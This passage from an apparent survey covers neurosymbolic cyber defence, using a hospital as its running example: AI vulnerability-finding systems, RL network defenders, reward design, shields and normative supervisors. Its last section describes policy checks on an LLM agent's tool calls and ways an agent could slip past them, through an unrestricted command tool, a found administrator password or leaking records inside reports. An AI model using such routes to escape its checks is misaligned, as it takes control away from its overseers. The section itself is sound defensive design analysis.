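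A system could earn up to two points for proving a flaw by submitting an input that made the program fail. A patch could earn up to six because it saves developers more work. It had to leave the program working, and the organisers tested it against the failing inputs from every team. The penalty for inaccuracy was small. A system whose submissions were right only half the time lost 6 per cent of its score for the task. Hospital staff would be much less forgiving of false alarms.

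The teams, in order of their final scores, divided the work in very different ways:

| Place | Team | How it used models and classical tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | Many independent methods of both kinds, sharing inputs, with eight agents for repairs |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows, with mid-range models only where older tools fell short |
| 3 | Theori | Agents built on models at the centre, working through lists of suspected flaws |
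| 4 | Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate strategies for models, with standard fuzzers alongside |
| 5 | Shellphish | The widest range of techniques, in 53 components |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing and program analysis, with models in supporting roles |
| 7 | Lacrosse | Fuzzing to trigger flaws, with models for analysis and repair |

All seven teams ran several fuzzers in parallel. In six systems, language models also wrote short Python scripts that generated starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually after reading the code to work out what format the program expected. In a program that reads medical images, for example, a random string rarely gets past the first lines, but an input in roughly the right format can reach much deeper code. Five teams also had agents shortlist suspicious code with the help of static analysers, and five had models try to write an input that would make the program fail.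 When that didn't work, the fuzzer could still use the input as a starting point.

The two teams that relied on fuzzing alone to trigger flaws came last, which suggests, though only weakly, that models helped with the search, since the teams also differed in skill and in how well they repaired flaws. The ranking is even weaker evidence about how much freedom to give a model, because Trail of Bits, which restricted its models closely, finished just ahead of Theori, which didn't. Teams with a broad approach finished first and fifth, so breadth didn't guarantee a high place either.

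The tasks also suited classical tools. Every scored project came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds inputs to part of the software. Five projects without one were not scored. Every team could reliably check its models' guesses by running the program to see whether a flaw was real. The hospital would have to write harnesses for the portal before using a system like these, and the harnesses would cover only the parts that somebody chose to test.

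### A planner that keeps track of a test

A longer job, such as an authorised security test of the hospital's network, needs a record of progress as well as a check on each step. A language model working alone may repeat a step, forget what it found an hour earlier, or start on a machine that staff never agreed to let it touch. A classical planner can keep the record. It stores the current state as a list of facts and describes each action by the facts it needs and the facts it adds:

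```
scan(M):     needs inScope(M), reachable(M)    adds scanned(M)
confirm(M):  needs scanned(M)                  adds confirmed(M)
report(M):   needs confirmed(M)                adds reported(M)
```

If the goal is `reported(portal)`, the planner searches for actions that lead to it and finds the sequence scan, confirm, report. The model then carries out one action at a time. For example, it might read the scanner's output to check whether the vendor's patch is missing. The result goes back into the list of facts. If the portal doesn't respond, the planner removes `reachable(portal)` and looks for another sequence. It never plans a scan of the nurses' workstation if staff have left that machine out of scope.

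The planner can use only the actions that somebody has described, and, like the hospital's Datalog rules, it will draw wrong conclusions if the model gives it a false fact.

Hakim and colleagues include language models paired with symbolic planners among the hybrid systems in their survey, but the measured gains they cite come from a broader kind of structure, such as dividing a job among several agents. VulnBot, a network-testing program that works this way, had a completion rate of 30.3 per cent, compared with 9.09 per cent for its baseline. This shows that dividing up a long job can help a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much a planner would add.

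*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of structure on a defensive task, again without a classical planner. Its agents proposed changes to a network, such as new firewall rules, to hinder a known attacker. One agent suggested a change, another turned it into commands for real devices, and a third criticised the commands. The system then repeated the recorded attack on an emulated copy of the network and compared the attacker's progress with and without the change. It also tested whether machines could still reach each other and the internet.

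Over 1,782 attempts, 46.7 per cent of the changes slowed the attack and kept the connections working. A single agent with the same model and tools managed 10.7 per cent. About three-quarters of the gain came from splitting the work into roles and the rest from the critic. Both systems were scored by replaying the attack, so the scoring method can't explain the difference.

The evaluation counted any reduction in the attacker's progress as success. The attacker also followed a fixed script, so a real one might find another way. The connection test would also be too weak for the hospital, because a change could leave every machine reachable and still block the service nurses use to see allergy records. Staff would have to add a test for that service before they could trust the agents to propose changes.

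### Agents with little hand-built structure

All these systems build in their designers' ideas of how a model should work. Sutton argues that general methods overtake hand-built ones, which suggests that stronger models will make such designs unnecessary. There is already evidence for this in vulnerability detection. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared IRIS and other specialised systems with two general-purpose coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Neither agent had a security-specific pipeline. They received a prompt, the code and their usual tools, with internet search turned off.

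The comparison included 105 known flaws in Java projects, from the same four classes as the original test of IRIS. Adding up the results for each class gives these totals:

| Method | Model | Flaws found (of 105) | Warnings | Warnings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | None | 17 | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS | GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS | GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 51% |
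| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 | 30% |

IRIS still beat CodeQL, but both agents beat IRIS by a wide margin. The comparison between IRIS and Codex is the most informative because both used GPT-5.4. The model found 33 flaws and produced 443 warnings in IRIS, compared with 60 flaws and 117 warnings in Codex, where it was free to explore. IRIS also found fewer flaws with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, though it raised many fewer false alarms. Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that fixed workflows can limit a strong model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the gap may now be wider.

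A general agent also has good reason not to start from a static analyser's report. The report points it to code that existing rules describe, and an agent that works through the report may never look elsewhere. If the report is mostly wrong, as it was for gpac, the agent uses up its budget dismissing false warnings. The report would have added little in this test, because the model-based systems already found most of what the traditional analysers did.

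Since the 105 flaws were public, the agents may have remembered some of them. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran every system on 24 current projects or parts of projects, nearly all in versions newer than the models' training data. Codex gave only 44 warnings in total, nine of them false. Claude Code did much worse, with 74 per cent of its warnings false on C and C++ code and 82 per cent on Java. For IRIS with GPT-4, 98 per cent of warnings were false.

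The figure for Codex may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers used Codex to judge which warnings were correct, and it was more likely to agree with its own reasoning than with another system's. People checked 621 of these judgements and found 94 per cent of them right, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain, so the test can't measure how many Codex missed by issuing so few warnings.

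These agents had little structure, but they could run commands, and the researchers saw them use ordinary text-search tools to find their way around the code. An agent that can run commands can also compile a program, step through it with a debugger, or run it with a crash detector attached. The comparison shows that a strong model can choose its own order of work better than IRIS's designers did. The researchers never tested the model without tools, so we can't tell from this comparison how it would have done without them.

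### Search, verification or neither

Explicit knowledge still improved the search, even for the strongest agents. Many programs have their own functions for requesting and releasing memory, and a flaw arises when one path through the code never releases what it took. Li, Jiang and colleagues gave four systems a complete list of these functions and tested them again on 50 known flaws of this type:

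| System | Flaws found without the list | Flaws found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit, a specialised system using GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |

The static analyser gained the most from the list, but even with it found fewer flaws than either agent did without it. The agents also improved a lot, with Claude Code's misses falling from ten to two. However, the list in this test was perfect, and somebody has to make it. A program can at least collect the candidate functions, as in the first step of IRIS, so that the model only has to classify them.

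The flaws the two agents missed tended to be in larger files than the flaws they found. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for functions that request memory but missed the ones the project had defined itself. File size made little difference to IRIS, because CodeQL traces a compact map of the program.

Classical tools are also cheaper for repeated searches. In the same study, scanning one project with a specialised system cost up to $1,248, and the slowest scan took more than three days. A checker like KNighter's costs very little to rerun each time the code changes. For the portal, the hospital could have an agent examine the code thoroughly once, then turn each confirmed flaw into a checker that runs on every new version.

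The case for verification is stronger, though less direct. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that many of Claude Code's false alarms arose because it tended to report suspicious code before establishing that data could follow the path it described. An input that makes the program fail would settle many such cases, as it did for every team in DARPA's final. None of these studies tested how much a crash detector would improve the precision of an agent's warnings, but the agent's own judgment is clearly a poor substitute for one.

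The remaining flaws break no built-in rule, such as the portal showing one patient another's results. A language model may well find this kind of flaw by reading the code, while a static analyser with standard rules would probably miss it. To confirm the flaw, a program needs the rule that patients may see only their own results. Once the hospital has written that rule down, a test can log in as one invented patient, request another's file and report a failure if the portal sends it.

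## Combining expert rules with reinforcement learning in network defence

Staff can repeatedly test whether the portal leaks a patient's file, but if the agent cuts off the portal during an attack, they can't replay the attack to see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers therefore let agents practise in simulated networks, where reinforcement learning can try each response thousands of times. Experts can still shape what the agent learns there.

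### The decision problem

Time in the simulation advances in steps. At each step the network is in some true state, such as "an intruder controls the portal", which the agent can't see. The agent gets an observation, made up of alerts and the results of its own checks, and chooses an action. The network then changes, partly because of that action and partly because of what the intruder and ordinary users do, and the agent receives a reward. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected value of

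$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

as large as possible, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one.

In the hospital, the agent could analyse the portal for malicious files, remove a malicious process, restore the portal to an earlier clean state, or block its connection to the database. Some of these responses would interrupt care on the ward, so the reward must penalise disruption as well as intrusion.

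Much of the research uses CybORG, a simulator in which a defender and an attacker act on the same network. A defence research group from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used it to build the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions. In CAGE 2, one defender protects a network of 13 machines from an intruder who tries to get from a user's computer to a critical server. The defender sees 52 bits, four for each machine, and has 145 possible actions (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*).

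CAGE 4 is larger, with five defenders protecting seven zones of 4 to 16 machines each. One defender may have 242 actions to choose from. Simulated users work on the machines and sometimes cause false alarms. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, report that a quiet scan by the intruder raises an alert only a quarter of the time. If each scan's chance of detection is independent, four such scans in a row go unnoticed 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴). The defenders lose up to 10 points when the critical service is disrupted and 1 to 3 points each time a user tries and fails to reach a degraded service.

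### Where expertise can enter

| Place | What the hospital's experts could write |
|---|---|
| Observation | Keep every alert in view until somebody has dealt with it, and mark machines that hold a known malicious file |
| Reward | A minute without allergy records costs more than a minute without test results |
| Order of decisions | If a machine shows clear signs of an intruder, recover it before investigating others |
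| Allowed actions | Never keep the ward cut off from the database beyond a fixed time |

Choosing what the agent observes is the least conspicuous way to add expert knowledge, but it made a large difference in CAGE 4. The simulator reports each alert once and then drops it. Singh and colleagues stored alerts until a recovery action had dealt with them, which improved the reward by 12 per cent. Adding indicators of compromise, signs that an intruder has been on a machine, brought a further 42 per cent. These were mainly malicious files, and the observation ranked files with administrator privileges above those with an ordinary user's. Recording which machines had contacted a decoy, a fake service that no legitimate user needs, added another 11 per cent. The learning method was the same throughout, so the gains came from the experts' choice of what to include in the observation.

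An observation can also tie a policy too closely to one network. In CAGE 2, each bit of the observation describes a particular machine. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) swapped the names and operating systems of two servers and changed nothing else. The total score of one of their best defenders fell from −58.6 to −183.6, where 0 is perfect. Part of the fall probably came from decoys that no longer suited the machines they were on. The hospital could expect similar trouble after replacing a server, unless it had trained its defender on many versions of its network. Singh and colleagues trained theirs on 30 versions.

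### H-MARL: experts divide the work

Most of a CAGE 4 defender's 242 actions are the same few operations aimed at different machines. In Singh and colleagues' system, H-MARL (hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning), a master policy picks a type of task, and a sub-policy for that task picks the exact action and its target. Experts defined three tasks, which are Investigate, Recover (remove a malicious process or restore a machine) and Control Traffic (block or allow connections between zones). In the hospital, the master policy might pick Recover, and the Recover sub-policy would then pick restoring the portal. Each sub-policy receives only the information its task needs, so Recover receives information about machines with clear signs of compromise and not every alert.

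In the Expert version, the master policy is a hand-written rule. For the main tests it had two parts: if there are indicators of compromise, choose Recover; otherwise, choose Investigate. Only the sub-policies learn:

1. The defender adds the latest observation to its history.
2. The rule reads the history and picks a sub-policy.
3. The sub-policy reads its filtered version of the history and picks an action.
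4. The simulator carries out the action and returns a reward, which goes into that sub-policy's own memory.
5. After each episode (one complete run of the simulation), the training program updates every sub-policy from its own memory.

The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a policy can move at once. Let $w$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $A$ measure how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO increases the average of

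$$\min\bigl(wA,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where "clip" holds $w$ between the two limits. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a successful action that had a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. One lucky episode therefore can't overturn the whole policy.

The Meta version freezes the trained sub-policies and replaces the expert-written rule with a neural network, which chooses a sub-policy at each step and learns from the simulator's reward through PPO. The method still depends on experts to divide the work into tasks and to write the rule used while training the sub-policies.

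Singh and colleagues compared both versions with three baselines. One had a single policy for each defender and no division into tasks. The second also let the critic, the part of the training program that estimates future reward, see the whole network during training. The third, Collective, learned the master policy and sub-policies together from scratch. All of them used the improved observation, so the comparison tests the division of work and not the extra information. Scores are averages over 100 episodes of 500 steps, and closer to zero is better:

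| Method | Default attacker | Stealthy | Aggressive | Focused on the critical service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −129.5 | −99.5 | −118.2 | −173.2 |
| H-MARL Meta | −181.6 | −184.8 | −207.7 | −278.8 |
| Single policy | −179.8 | −165.8 | −227.9 | −247.2 |
| Single policy, critic sees everything | −245.7 | −217.5 | −256.0 | −333.0 |
| Collective | −237.6 | −204.2 | −282.5 | −350.2 |

The Expert version, which uses the hand-written rule, scored best against every attacker. Against the default attacker, it beat the single policy by 50 points, much more than chance differences between test episodes would explain. The lead is proportionally larger than the scores suggest, because about 60 of the points each one lost came from a part of the network that nobody can defend. Without those, the Expert version lost about 70 points and the single policy about 120.

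Learning the master policy brought no such gain. Meta scored about the same as the single policy against the default attacker, better against the aggressive one and worse against the other two. Its master policy converged three to five times faster, but that comparison excludes the earlier training of the sub-policies.

The reward hides a difference that would matter a great deal to a hospital. Against the default attacker, the single policy carried out 28 recoveries per episode on machines that had no intruder:

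| Method | Recoveries of infected machines | Recoveries of clean machines | Precision | Disruptions of the critical service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | 6.1 | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| H-MARL Meta | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| Single policy | 10.5 | 28.0 | 0.27 | 1.54 |
| Collective | 3.4 | 5.8 | 0.37 | 1.93 |

Meta and the single policy earn almost the same reward, but nurses would much prefer to work with Meta. If an agent interrupts a healthy workstation 28 times, the penalties may balance out in the simulation, but staff would have switched the agent off long before the 28th interruption.

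#### When the attacker changes

The four attackers in the test differ in how quietly they scan and what they aim for. Singh and colleagues seem to have trained the defenders separately against each one, so the scores measure how well a method learns to resist a known attacker, not how well a trained defender copes with an attacker it wasn't trained against.

A further experiment is closer to the hospital's situation. The researchers took sub-policies trained against the aggressive attacker, adjusted them briefly for a new attacker, and trained a new master policy. These agents scored −162.5 against the stealthy attacker and −265.0 against the one focused on the critical service, slightly better than Meta trained from scratch. The Recover sub-policy hardly needed adjusting, because a malicious file looks much the same whoever put it there, but the Investigate sub-policy had to learn a different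 strategy for each attacker. All the attackers followed fixed probabilities, so the experiment did not test attackers that adapt to the defence.

Wolk and colleagues tested trained CAGE 2 defenders against a new attacker without retraining them. The new attacker was less efficient than one used in training because it wasted time on machines it already controlled. A simple rule that only restores machines scored 10 per cent better against the new attacker than against the training one. Five of the six learned defenders did worse, by 11 to 65 per cent, apparently because the attacker took paths that had not come up in training. They still scored far better than the rule, at between −24.7 and −37.5 compared with −175.2.

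#### When the expert rule is poor

The Expert version lost its advantage when the third task, Control Traffic, was added. Blocking a connection can stop an intruder from spreading, but it also stops users from working, and the researchers had no good rule for when to do it. Their rule chose Recover if there were signs of compromise, and otherwise chose randomly between Investigate (75 per cent of the time) and Control Traffic (25 per cent). The Expert version's performance became unstable, while Meta's quickly settled at a better level.

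They then removed the penalty for failed user access and switched to an attacker that moved between zones more often. The Expert version recovered, and the defenders blocked connections four times as often. The instability therefore seems to have come from the conflict between stopping intruders and serving users. The experiment shows that learning does better than random choice when goals conflict. It doesn't rule out a better expert rule, such as blocking the hospital's portal only during a bulk download.

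### Behaviour trees with learned parts

H-MARL's master rule is a single "if". A behaviour tree can hold a longer set of decisions in a form that people can still read. At every step, the program goes through the tree from the top, and each part reports success, failure or "still running". A sequence stops at the first part that fails. A fallback tries its parts in order until one works. A tree for the hospital could look like this:

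```
Fallback
  Sequence
    Is the situation unlike anything in training?
    Ask a person
  Sequence
    Does any machine hold a known malicious file?
    Recover          (learned: picks the machine and the action)
  Investigate        (learned)
```

Staff can move or add a branch without touching the learned parts.

*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger tree for CAGE 2. One branch identifies which known strategy the attacker is following and selects a defence trained against it. Conditions in the tree check whether the situation still resembles the training data. The paper adds branches that infer the attacker's last action, which the defender never sees.

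Inferring the attacker's action takes three stages. In the first, one neural network reads the observations before and after a step, along with the defender's action, and produces a short list of numbers. A second network learns to predict the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and this list. The two train together, so the list comes to represent the attacker's contribution. In the second stage, another network learns to produce the same lists. In the third, a final network translates them into a named action and its target.

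| Attacker's strategy | Correct action and machine | Correct action and subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the critical server | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Wandering through each subnetwork in turn | 77.7% | 97.5% |
| Switching from wandering to direct | 83.8% | 95.9% |

The models had no extra training for the switching attacker, but they had already been trained on both of its strategies. If the tree recognises no strategy, it only logs the events for later study. The last neural network was also trained on the simulator's record of the attacker's actions. A hospital has no such record, so it would have to stage attacks on a copy of its computer network to get one. The predictions don't yet influence the defence, and Samaddar and colleagues leave it to future work to train a defender with them.

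Behaviour trees can also help defenders prepare for attackers with new abilities. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave the CAGE 2 attacker two new abilities: flooding machines with traffic and breaking in with much less chance of detection. Nobody had a good strategy for using these abilities, so they trained an attacker to find one. They wrote a behaviour tree of the stages of an attack and rewarded the attacker for progressing through it. They then retrained the defender against this attacker and the two original ones.

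The attacker with both new abilities disrupted the critical service in 63 per cent of time steps against KEEP, a strong existing defender, but in none after KEEP was retrained. When the attacker had only the quieter break-in added, retraining reduced disruption from 71 to 8 per cent of time steps. The retrained KEEP did slightly worse against the two original attackers, with its score falling from −14.9 to −21.2 in one case, but neither attacker disrupted the service.

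The expert knowledge in the attacker's reward made a large difference. An attacker that learned from CAGE 2's own reward managed only 15 per cent with the same new abilities, so a tester relying on that attacker would have thought KEEP much safer than it was. The winner of the CAGE 2 competition did even worse than KEEP. An attacker trained with the tree disrupted the winner's critical service in 66 per cent of steps using only the original abilities, although the competition's fixed attackers had never succeeded. The retrained defender was tested against the same learned attacker it had trained against, so its resistance to the next new strategy is unknown.

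### Expertise in the reward

Experts usually put their knowledge into a reward function as a table of numerical rewards and penalties. These values are easy to write but hard to justify. In Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the experts' table for another simulator deducts 20 points when the defender sets up a decoy. When asked for a more "proactive" defender, a language model proposed awarding 20 points for the same action, whether or not the decoy caught an attacker.

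Reward penalties also set trade-offs that designers may not have intended. In CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step that a user's computer is compromised, 1 point for each step that an enterprise server is compromised, and 1 point for restoring either. Ignoring the risk of spread, restoring a user's computer improves the score only if the intruder would otherwise have stayed for more than ten steps. But that risk matters, because every attack on the critical server starts from a user's computer.

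Bates and colleagues compared detailed rewards like this with sparse ones, which the defender receives only in a few clearly defined situations. They used CAGE 2 and Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which they varied the network from 2 to 50 machines. They trained each defender 25 times. Because rewards on different scales can't be compared, they scored every defender by the largest number of machines the attacker controlled at any moment in a step. Ordinary scoring uses only the state at the end of the step, so it misses a machine that the attacker takes and the defender immediately recovers.

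| Reward | Machines compromised, Yawning Titan | Machines compromised, CAGE 2 | Disruptions of the critical server per CAGE 2 episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 while the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 0.28 |
| +1 while safe, −1 in the worst case | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.56 |
| −1 in the worst case only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 4.93 |
| Detailed prices | 6.21 | 1.41 | 0.03 |

"Safe" means that no machine is compromised and, in CAGE 2, that the intruder has not moved beyond the users' computers. In the worst case, the defender loses every machine in Yawning Titan, or the intruder disrupts the critical server in CAGE 2.

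Rewarding safety worked well because every episode starts with a safe network, so the defender receives the reward straight away. Penalising only disasters worked badly because disasters become rarer as the defender improves, which leaves it little to learn from. In CAGE 2, the defenders rewarded for safety also restored fewer machines than those trained with detailed penalties (66 per episode against 86 for the simplest reward), even though they were not penalised for restoring machines. They concentrated on users' computers and kept the intruder there.

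The last column counts against Bates and colleagues' general preference for sparse rewards. The critical server was disrupted about once in 33 episodes with detailed penalties, but more than once in four with a reward of +1 for safety. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes in CAGE 2 were also worse under the sparse rewards. Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might fix this. They also suggest that the best way to protect the server may be to sacrifice other machines, which they consider untenable in practice.

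The hospital can't accept a score that counts all machines equally, because the ward matters more to it than the portal. It could keep the score simple but change what counts as safe, giving the agent +1 for each step in which the database is free of intruders and the nurses can read it. Experts would then define the goal, and the agent would learn the value of each action in training. The agent would still need retraining if the goal changed.

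Even with a well-chosen reward, a defender's performance depends on the order in which the simulator lets it and the attacker move. In the Yawning Titan simulator, defenders rewarded for safety and penalised in the worst case lost 0.9 machines on average when the attacker moved first in every step. They lost 4.5 when the order was random, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row.

### Shields

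A large penalty discourages an action, but a large enough expected gain can outweigh it. Some of the hospital's rules should hold whatever the agent expects to gain. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a shield to enforce such rules. This separate program uses a safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings to stop any action that could lead to breaking that rule. It also works during training, when the agent is still trying things out.

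Suppose the rule is that the agent must never keep the ward cut off from the database for more than two steps in a row. The builder first writes the rule as an automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed moves between them. Its states are 0, 1, 2 and "broken", where the numbers count consecutive steps without access. A step with access returns the count to 0, and a step without access raises it by one. A third consecutive step without access moves the automaton to "broken", which it never leaves.

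The shield also needs a model of what each action does. Here, the agent can keep the database online, cut it off for one step, or restore it. A restore takes the database offline for two steps, and the agent can't interrupt it. Combining the count with this model gives a set of situations, such as "count 1, no restore running". The shield has to find those from which the agent can always keep the rule. Let $W_0$ contain every situation in which the rule is unbroken, then repeat

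$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action keeps every possible next situation in } W_i \,\}$$

until nothing changes. In this example, the calculation removes "count 2, restore half finished". The rule is still intact at that point, but the second half of the restore will break it and the agent can do nothing to prevent that. The shield then blocks every action that could lead outside the remaining set:

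| Steps without access so far | Keep online | Cut off for one step | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

A checker that looked only one step ahead would allow a restore in the middle row, because the count would rise only to 2, but the shield blocks it because of the step after that. Every situation in the final set has at least one allowed action, so the agent never gets stuck. The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses or replace only its unsafe choices afterwards.

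The guarantee is a mathematical proof about the model, so it holds in the hospital only as far as the model matches the real network. If a restore sometimes takes three steps, the shield will allow one at count 0 and the ward will be cut off for too long. A builder can account for this by modelling a restore as taking two or three steps. The shield then blocks every restore of the database, and a person would have to authorise one. A cautious model is more likely to be right, but it leaves the agent less able to respond.

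If the rule covers what the intruder does, the model must also include the intruder. The agent cannot stop an intruder who controls the database from switching it off, so a rule that the ward must always have access would leave no safe situations and nothing for a shield to enforce. The hospital's rule avoids this because it limits only interruptions that the agent causes.

The shield must also be able to observe whatever the rule mentions. It can count interruptions using the agent's commands and a test query that the workstation sends to the database at every step. A rule against restoring clean machines would be much harder to enforce because the defender can't see whether a machine is clean. The shield would have to rely on the same uncertain alerts as the agent, so its guarantee would be no more reliable than those alerts.

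Finally, a shield enforces only the rule it is given. An agent that keeps the database online while an intruder copies every record does not break the rule about the ward, so the shield does not stop the agent.

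## Setting limits and ethical priorities

The hospital could add a rule against data theft, but that rule may conflict with the one that protects the ward's access. Suppose the hospital's agent has blocked the portal's connection to the records database, but records are still leaving by a route nobody has identified. Isolating the database by cutting all its connections would stop the theft, but it would also stop nurses from looking up allergies until somebody reconnected it.

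### The values at stake and who ranks them

Patients have an interest in both privacy and safety. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a record once it has leaked, and a nurse who can't see a patient's allergy may give a drug that kills. Availability, meaning that a service works when people need it, matters more for the ward than for the portal. The agent's response can also harm third parties. For example, it might trace the stolen files to an outside server and try to delete them there, when the server belongs to a school that the intruder had also broken into.

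None of these values always takes priority. A ward that printed its allergy list an hour ago can manage without the database for a while, and the theft of three appointment times wouldn't justify cutting off a full ward. Any ranking the hospital adopts has to depend on facts like these.

The agent's builder can program any ranking but has no authority to choose one. The security team shouldn't choose alone either, because it sees the theft but not the patients. Nurses and doctors know how an hour without records affects care, and lawyers know what data-protection law requires. Patients bear both harms, but nobody can consult them during an attack. The hospital's management is accountable for the outcome, so it should settle the ranking with these groups beforehand and set a date to review it. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) likewise holds that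 evidence about a system's ethics must include the process people use to oversee and revise it.

### A duty with an exception

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, writes O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q holds", with F for "forbidden" and P for "permitted". Four norms are enough for the hospital's conflict:

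```
1. O(isolate | theft)
2. F(isolate | staleList)                            overrides 1
3. O(callManager | theft, staleList, notYetCalled)
4. shutDown counts as isolate
```

The ward prints a list of its patients' allergies and medicines, and `staleList` is true when the latest printout is more than four hours old. Norm 1 is the default duty, and norm 2 is the exception. Norm 3 specifies what the agent should do when it is not allowed to isolate the database.

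Norm 4 is what Neufeld calls a constitutive norm, which defines a term instead of giving an order. In her example from traffic law, a ban on proceeding at a red light covers a right turn only if turning right counts as proceeding. Without norm 4, the agent could shut the database down and still obey the ban on isolating it.

| Theft under way? | Age of the printed list | What the norms imply |
|---|---|---|
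| Yes | 1 hour | The agent must isolate the database |
| Yes | 6 hours | It must not isolate the database and must call the duty manager |
| No | 1 hour | It may isolate the database or leave it alone |
| No | 6 hours | It must not isolate the database |

The hospital could have written the exception as a permission, P(not isolate | staleList). That would only lift the duty to isolate the database, so the agent could still do so if its learned policy favoured it. A builder therefore has to ask staff whether they mean "you don't have to cut off the ward" or "never cut off the ward".

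The norms also depend on how the agent establishes that a theft is happening. If `theft` came straight from a detector with a precision of 2 per cent, norm 1 would make the agent isolate the database about 50 times for each real attack. The hospital should therefore set `theft` to true only after a person or an independent source has confirmed the alarm.

### A supervisor over a learned policy

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a program in 2021 that applies such norms to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that ethical and legal norms differ only in how they arise, not in what follows from them, so the hospital could write its data-protection duties and its ward policy in the same language. Their normative supervisor works like this at each step:

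1. A labelling function turns the agent's current situation into facts, such as `theft` and `staleList`.
2. The supervisor adds the norms, along with a statement that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by logic, works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes whichever remaining action its learned policy rates highest.

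Suppose the learned policy rates isolation highest while the printed list is six hours old. Norm 2 rules out isolation. Norm 3 requires the call, which rules out every other action for that step because the agent can take only one action at a time. Once the agent has called, norm 3 no longer applies and the agent can go back to looking for the leak.

Staff can change the norms without retraining the agent, because the supervisor is separate from the policy. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), from the same group, places the supervisor in the control loop of an agent that has already learned its task. The theorem prover is also fast, since its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the set of facts and norms.

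A shield needs a model of what every action leads to. The supervisor needs only the labels, but it can't look ahead, so it would allow a long database restore that begins just before the printed list goes stale. Neufeld considers the temporal logic behind most shields well suited to simple safety limits but awkward for legal and ethical norms, which have definitions and exceptions. The hospital may need both a shield and the supervisor.

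Sometimes every available action breaks a norm, for example when the telephone system is down and the agent can't call anyone. The supervisor then scores each action by how much it violates the normative system and recommends the one that violates it least. This again raises the question of how to rank the norms. If the score only counted broken norms, a hospital that wrote three norms about privacy and one about safety would unintentionally make privacy three times as important as safety.

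Norms can also specify what to do after someone breaks one, such as "if the ward has lost access while its list was stale, print a new list from the backup". Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) handles such cases by penalising an agent for violations while it learns.

The evidence for these methods comes from small problems. Neufeld's 2022 experiment used a simplified Pac-Man game in which the norms forbade eating ghosts, although eating them raises the score. Whenever the prover derived that an action was forbidden, the agent received a punishment. She tried both adding a weighted punishment to the game's score and ranking compliance strictly above the score. Both methods led to the same best policy, whatever the size of the punishment. None of this work tested the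 supervisor on a network under attack, which is much harder to label correctly than a Pac-Man maze.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

An agent built on a language model has no list of action scores to filter. It acts by writing tool calls, structured requests that name a tool and the values to use with it, and ordinary software then carries them out. A builder can place a policy check between the model and the tools. The check compares each call with a written list and uses the first line that fits:

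```
allow  block(portal, database)
allow  isolate(database)    if theft confirmed and list under 4 hours old
ask    isolate(database)
deny   everything else
```

The third line sends the request to the duty manager. The last line covers every tool and machine not mentioned elsewhere, including anything outside the hospital.

The check examines only the tool call, not the reasoning behind it, so a persuasive but wrong argument for isolating the database has no effect. Its effectiveness depends on how narrow the tools are. If one tool runs any command the model types, the check would have to predict the effect of arbitrary text, and a model could shut down the database with a command that never mentions isolation. The agent must also have no way to act without passing the check, and an administrator's password found in a file could give it one.

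Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. An agent may be allowed to read a patient's record and to send a status report, but it can leak the record by putting it in the report. To prevent this, the check would have to track where the contents of each message came from, much as taint analysis does for data in a program.

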